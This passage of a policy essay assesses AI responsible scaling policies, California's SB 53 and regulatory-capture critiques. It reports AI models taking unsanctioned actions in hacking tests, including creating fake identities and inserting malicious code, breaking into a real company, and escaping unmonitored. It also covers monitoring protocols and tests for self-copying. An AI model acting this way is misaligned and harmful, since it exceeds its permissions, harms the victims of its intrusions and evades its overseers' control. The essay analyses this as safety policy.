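The real history is closer to the second calculation, because many of the dozen frameworks that existed by early 2026 followed Anthropic's. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* suggests another reason for copying, which is that startups may find safety reports useful as these become a normal expectation in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. Such a startup would want the report even if it thought the tests were worthless.

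Imitation is a less convincing explanation for the governments that moved first. California had no other state to copy. The Trump administration ordered its threshold for hacking ability despite its hostility to earlier safety policy. The European Code went beyond what any company was doing. A few considered decisions like these are better evidence of merit than a dozen similar company documents.

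### Evidence of danger and evidence of benefit

Whether later events supported the ideas depends on whether the claim is that AI models would gain dangerous abilities or that thresholds and frameworks reduce the resulting harm.

The evidence that AI models can be dangerous is now very strong, and the people who wanted to test for such dangers in 2023 were right. Models have taken over a hardened test network without human help, and OpenAI's models broke into a real company. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during its hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

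None of this establishes that the frameworks work, and neither does the absence of a catastrophe. If frameworks halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the probability of three years without one would rise only from 0.98³ ≈ 0.94 to 0.99³ ≈ 0.97. Three such years are therefore very weak evidence that the frameworks work.

A better test is whether a framework has made a company do something costly that it would not otherwise have done. Apart from Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, the best example is OpenAI's handling of Astra, an unreleased model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework then required it to slow development until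 it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, including use outside training and testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the monitored activity, and reports "great cost and delays" from its new security standards.

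The threshold seems to have caused some of this, though it is hard to say how much. OpenAI ties two measures specifically to Astra's possible Critical rating: the strictest security for work involving the model, and the monitoring of all its tool use. But OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face, and even a company with no framework would probably have tightened security after its models had hacked somebody.

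The same events also count against the frameworks. OpenAI had had one since 2023, and it didn't prevent the break-in. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had decided days earlier that it didn't need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two companies had similar frameworks and similar recent incidents but reached opposite decisions.

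There is now decent evidence that thresholds can change what companies do. The case that these changes have prevented harm still rests mostly on plausibility. Closer monitoring should catch some break-ins, for example, but nobody has measured how many.

### Did adopters improve the ideas?

California's SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published framework, which METR had no power to do. It also requires developers to report dangerous deception by their models, which Wiener's office calls a world first. The European Code requires more detail than SB 53, but companies give that detail privately to officials, while the public can read what companies publish under SB 53.

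Other changes weakened the ideas. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) compares SB 53 with a set of principles for AI and gives it two out of five for safety. It also criticizes the law for leaving out basic measures such as oversight by a company's board. The White House accord later included a board committee, but only as part of a voluntary pledge.

One important weakness in the original design remains. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that company frameworks concentrate on preventing a disaster and hardly plan for what happens if prevention fails. Nuclear regulators and health agencies have agreed ways of alerting each other, but AI companies might have to hold their first conversations about a shared emergency while it is happening. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and agencies would file their plans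 for responding to set scenarios, but no government has adopted anything like it.

The adopters made the ideas more enforceable and more public, but mostly not more demanding. This would be an improvement to someone who valued RSPs for their disclosures, but not to someone who valued them for the promise to stop.

### An idea designed to please both sides

METR designed RSPs to attract people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. That could be a merit of the idea or just a way of selling it. A calculation with invented numbers helps distinguish the two.

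Suppose releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 units and holding back a harmless one causes a loss of 10. A pessimist thinks the next model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and an optimist thinks it has a 2% chance. The table gives the expected loss from each policy, using each person's estimate.

| Policy | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 50 | 2 |
| Always stop | 5 | 9.8 |
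| Stop if a perfect test finds danger | 0 | 0 |
| Stop if a test that is wrong 30% of the time finds danger | 16.5 | 3.5 |

With a perfect test, both people prefer testing to any other option, and neither has to change their mind about the risk. When people can't settle a disagreement, a policy that both sides have good reason to accept is better than one that one side will fight.

With the poor test, the two no longer agree, because the pessimist would rather stop and the optimist would rather release whatever the result. This is roughly what happened when Anthropic's biological tests could show neither that its models were safe nor that they were dangerous. Mengesha cites similar experiments in which players had to invest together to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When players were uncertain where the danger point lay, investment collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate.

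METR warned in 2023 that the science was very new and that there was no guarantee of tests that would catch real dangers without constant false alarms. It was also open about wanting broad appeal, so this was not manipulation in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, which involves disguising what one wants. The design had merit and was also a strategy for winning support, but only its merit depended on good tests, so the idea could spread faster than the science needed to make it work.

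METR also wrote that it had designed RSPs as a first step for worried companies, rather than for policymakers. A company that voluntarily sets its own thresholds is doing more than it has to. The weak thresholds that a law like SB 53 allows are therefore more the fault of how legislators used the idea than of the idea itself.

### The argument from self-interest

The selective adoption argument starts from the same weakness. Companies had good reasons to support a law that required roughly what they were already doing. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reports that Anthropic wrote in the bill's favour that it would formalise existing processes. Wiener's office said the bill would "establish a level playing field", which is worth money to a company that already pays for safety work and competes with others that might not.

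Newsom also gained, because he could sign a law on a subject that worried voters without the provisions that had most alarmed the industry. Before the decision, Jim Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, had said of the governor, "He needs money from the tech industry."

The harshest version of the argument is the charge of regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes George Stigler, the economist who formalised the theory, as saying that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". The paper considers AI especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators do, and a few firms have most of the resources.

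#### The charge from the right

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said wanted to use its influence in California to make law for the whole country (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

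Sacks left his post as AI adviser in March 2026 to co-chair the president's science council, and in August he repeated the argument on a podcast (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences, and it is known for long queues. Sacks argues that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet, and that these rules remove startups and freely downloadable models from the competition.

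#### The charge from critics of big technology companies

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), whose politics are very different, argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that AI companies use their influence to keep regulation weak. They list 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of ethics or safety without taking meaningful action. They complain that the drafters of the European Code diluted it at each stage until protections for human rights became optional.

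Birhane and colleagues read 100 news articles about AI regulation and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The count is weak evidence of how common capture is, and they don't claim otherwise. They drew a quarter of the articles from a collection that researchers had already compiled. The two people who read each article agreed completely on its mechanisms for only 21 articles before they discussed their differences.

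The justifications for capture that they encountered most often were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint. Sacks makes all three arguments himself, so by their standards his campaign against Anthropic would look a lot like capture.

SB 53 can't be both so demanding that only the largest companies can comply and so weak that those companies don't mind it, so the two charges can't both be right.

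Some critics add that talk of extinction helps technology executives dominate the debate while they argue for self-regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal claim, because executives are prominent but not alone in the debate, and companies in many markets prefer self-regulation even when no one mentions extinction.

### Replies and rejoinders

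The text of SB 53 weakens Sacks' version. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), a reply by Anthropic's chief executive, says that the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption. A company that wanted to crush startups would not normally propose exempting them. The statement slightly overstates the exemption, since smaller frontier developers still have some duties, but few startups can afford to train a frontier model.

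The behaviour of Anthropic's rivals is even harder for Sacks to explain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53, Nolan reports. The three rivals could all afford to comply, so a law that kept out newcomers should have pleased them. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the European Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The same month, according to Transformer, Meta launched a political fund to resist AI regulation, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed another.

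Companies have also borne costs. OpenAI delayed research and gave up computing power, and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse annoy some legitimate customers.

Sacks can reply that SB 53 is only the beginning. He argues that any federal agency for AI would create long queues for approval and slow America in its competition with China. A startup founder might add that nobody starts a company hoping to stay below $500 million in revenue. These are fair arguments against licensing, which no American law on frontier AI requires. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite the rules they must follow, but concedes that big chains probably find compliance easier.

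Critics of big technology companies have a better reply, which is that companies that adopt rules selectively would be expected to fight a strict bill and then accept a weak one. Even Anthropic, the friendliest of the companies, had asked for changes to SB 1047. Amodei later said the company had feared that "precise tests would be too rigid", according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. He may well have been right, but a company also can't argue its way out of a rigid test.

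The size of the penalties also supports these critics. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, and in August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

They can also explain away most of what the companies gave up. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI's pause was a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but that more of the company's researchers would have left without it. Several senior safety staff had already left. So the pause may have helped OpenAI even if it helped no one else.

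If opposing a bill is self-interest, supporting it is self-interest, and paying for safeguards is a way to keep staff, then nothing a company does could count against this reasoning. Critics need to be able to name some conduct that would. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest training run comes fairly close, because the company was preparing for a possible share sale and its main rival had just announced that it had no need to pause.

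### Where self-interest explains more, and where it fails

Legislators kept the paperwork from the 2023 proposals and dropped most of the outside control, which selective adoption explains better than the other two accounts do. If the network had controlled the agenda, its more demanding proposals should have done better. If proposals had succeeded on merit, outside audits should have survived in California, because the state's own experts had recommended independent checks and nobody had shown that these were a bad idea.

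Mengesha suggests that companies resist precise commitments, even when they accept the general aim, because a written trigger exposes the trade-offs they are making and limits their managers' discretion. That discretion is useful when a competitor might act unexpectedly. Vague wording also leaves more room to bargain with regulators. This explanation fits the timing of some revisions. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before that standard first applied. OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework 11 days after concluding that Astra might have reached the highest hacking threshold. OpenAI's revision may still not fit the explanation, since the company plans to include its new safeguards in the revised framework, and most of the old one dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

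Self-interest is a much worse explanation for why any law passed at all. Having no law would cost AI companies the least, and some of the industry's political spending was meant to secure that outcome. California still passed a law, with disclosure duties that went beyond normal practice. Li and Raji also had no obvious commercial reason to help write a report that supported such duties.

The argument from self-interest also can't explain why these particular proposals were available. A company that only wanted good publicity in 2023 could have published some ethical principles, as many had before, or funded a university centre. It had no reason to invent a test for whether a chatbot can copy itself onto rented computers, and even less reason to promise to stop work if the chatbot passed. Companies and governments could choose the convenient parts of the RSP only because METR and Anthropic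 had already written the full policy, including the inconvenient parts.
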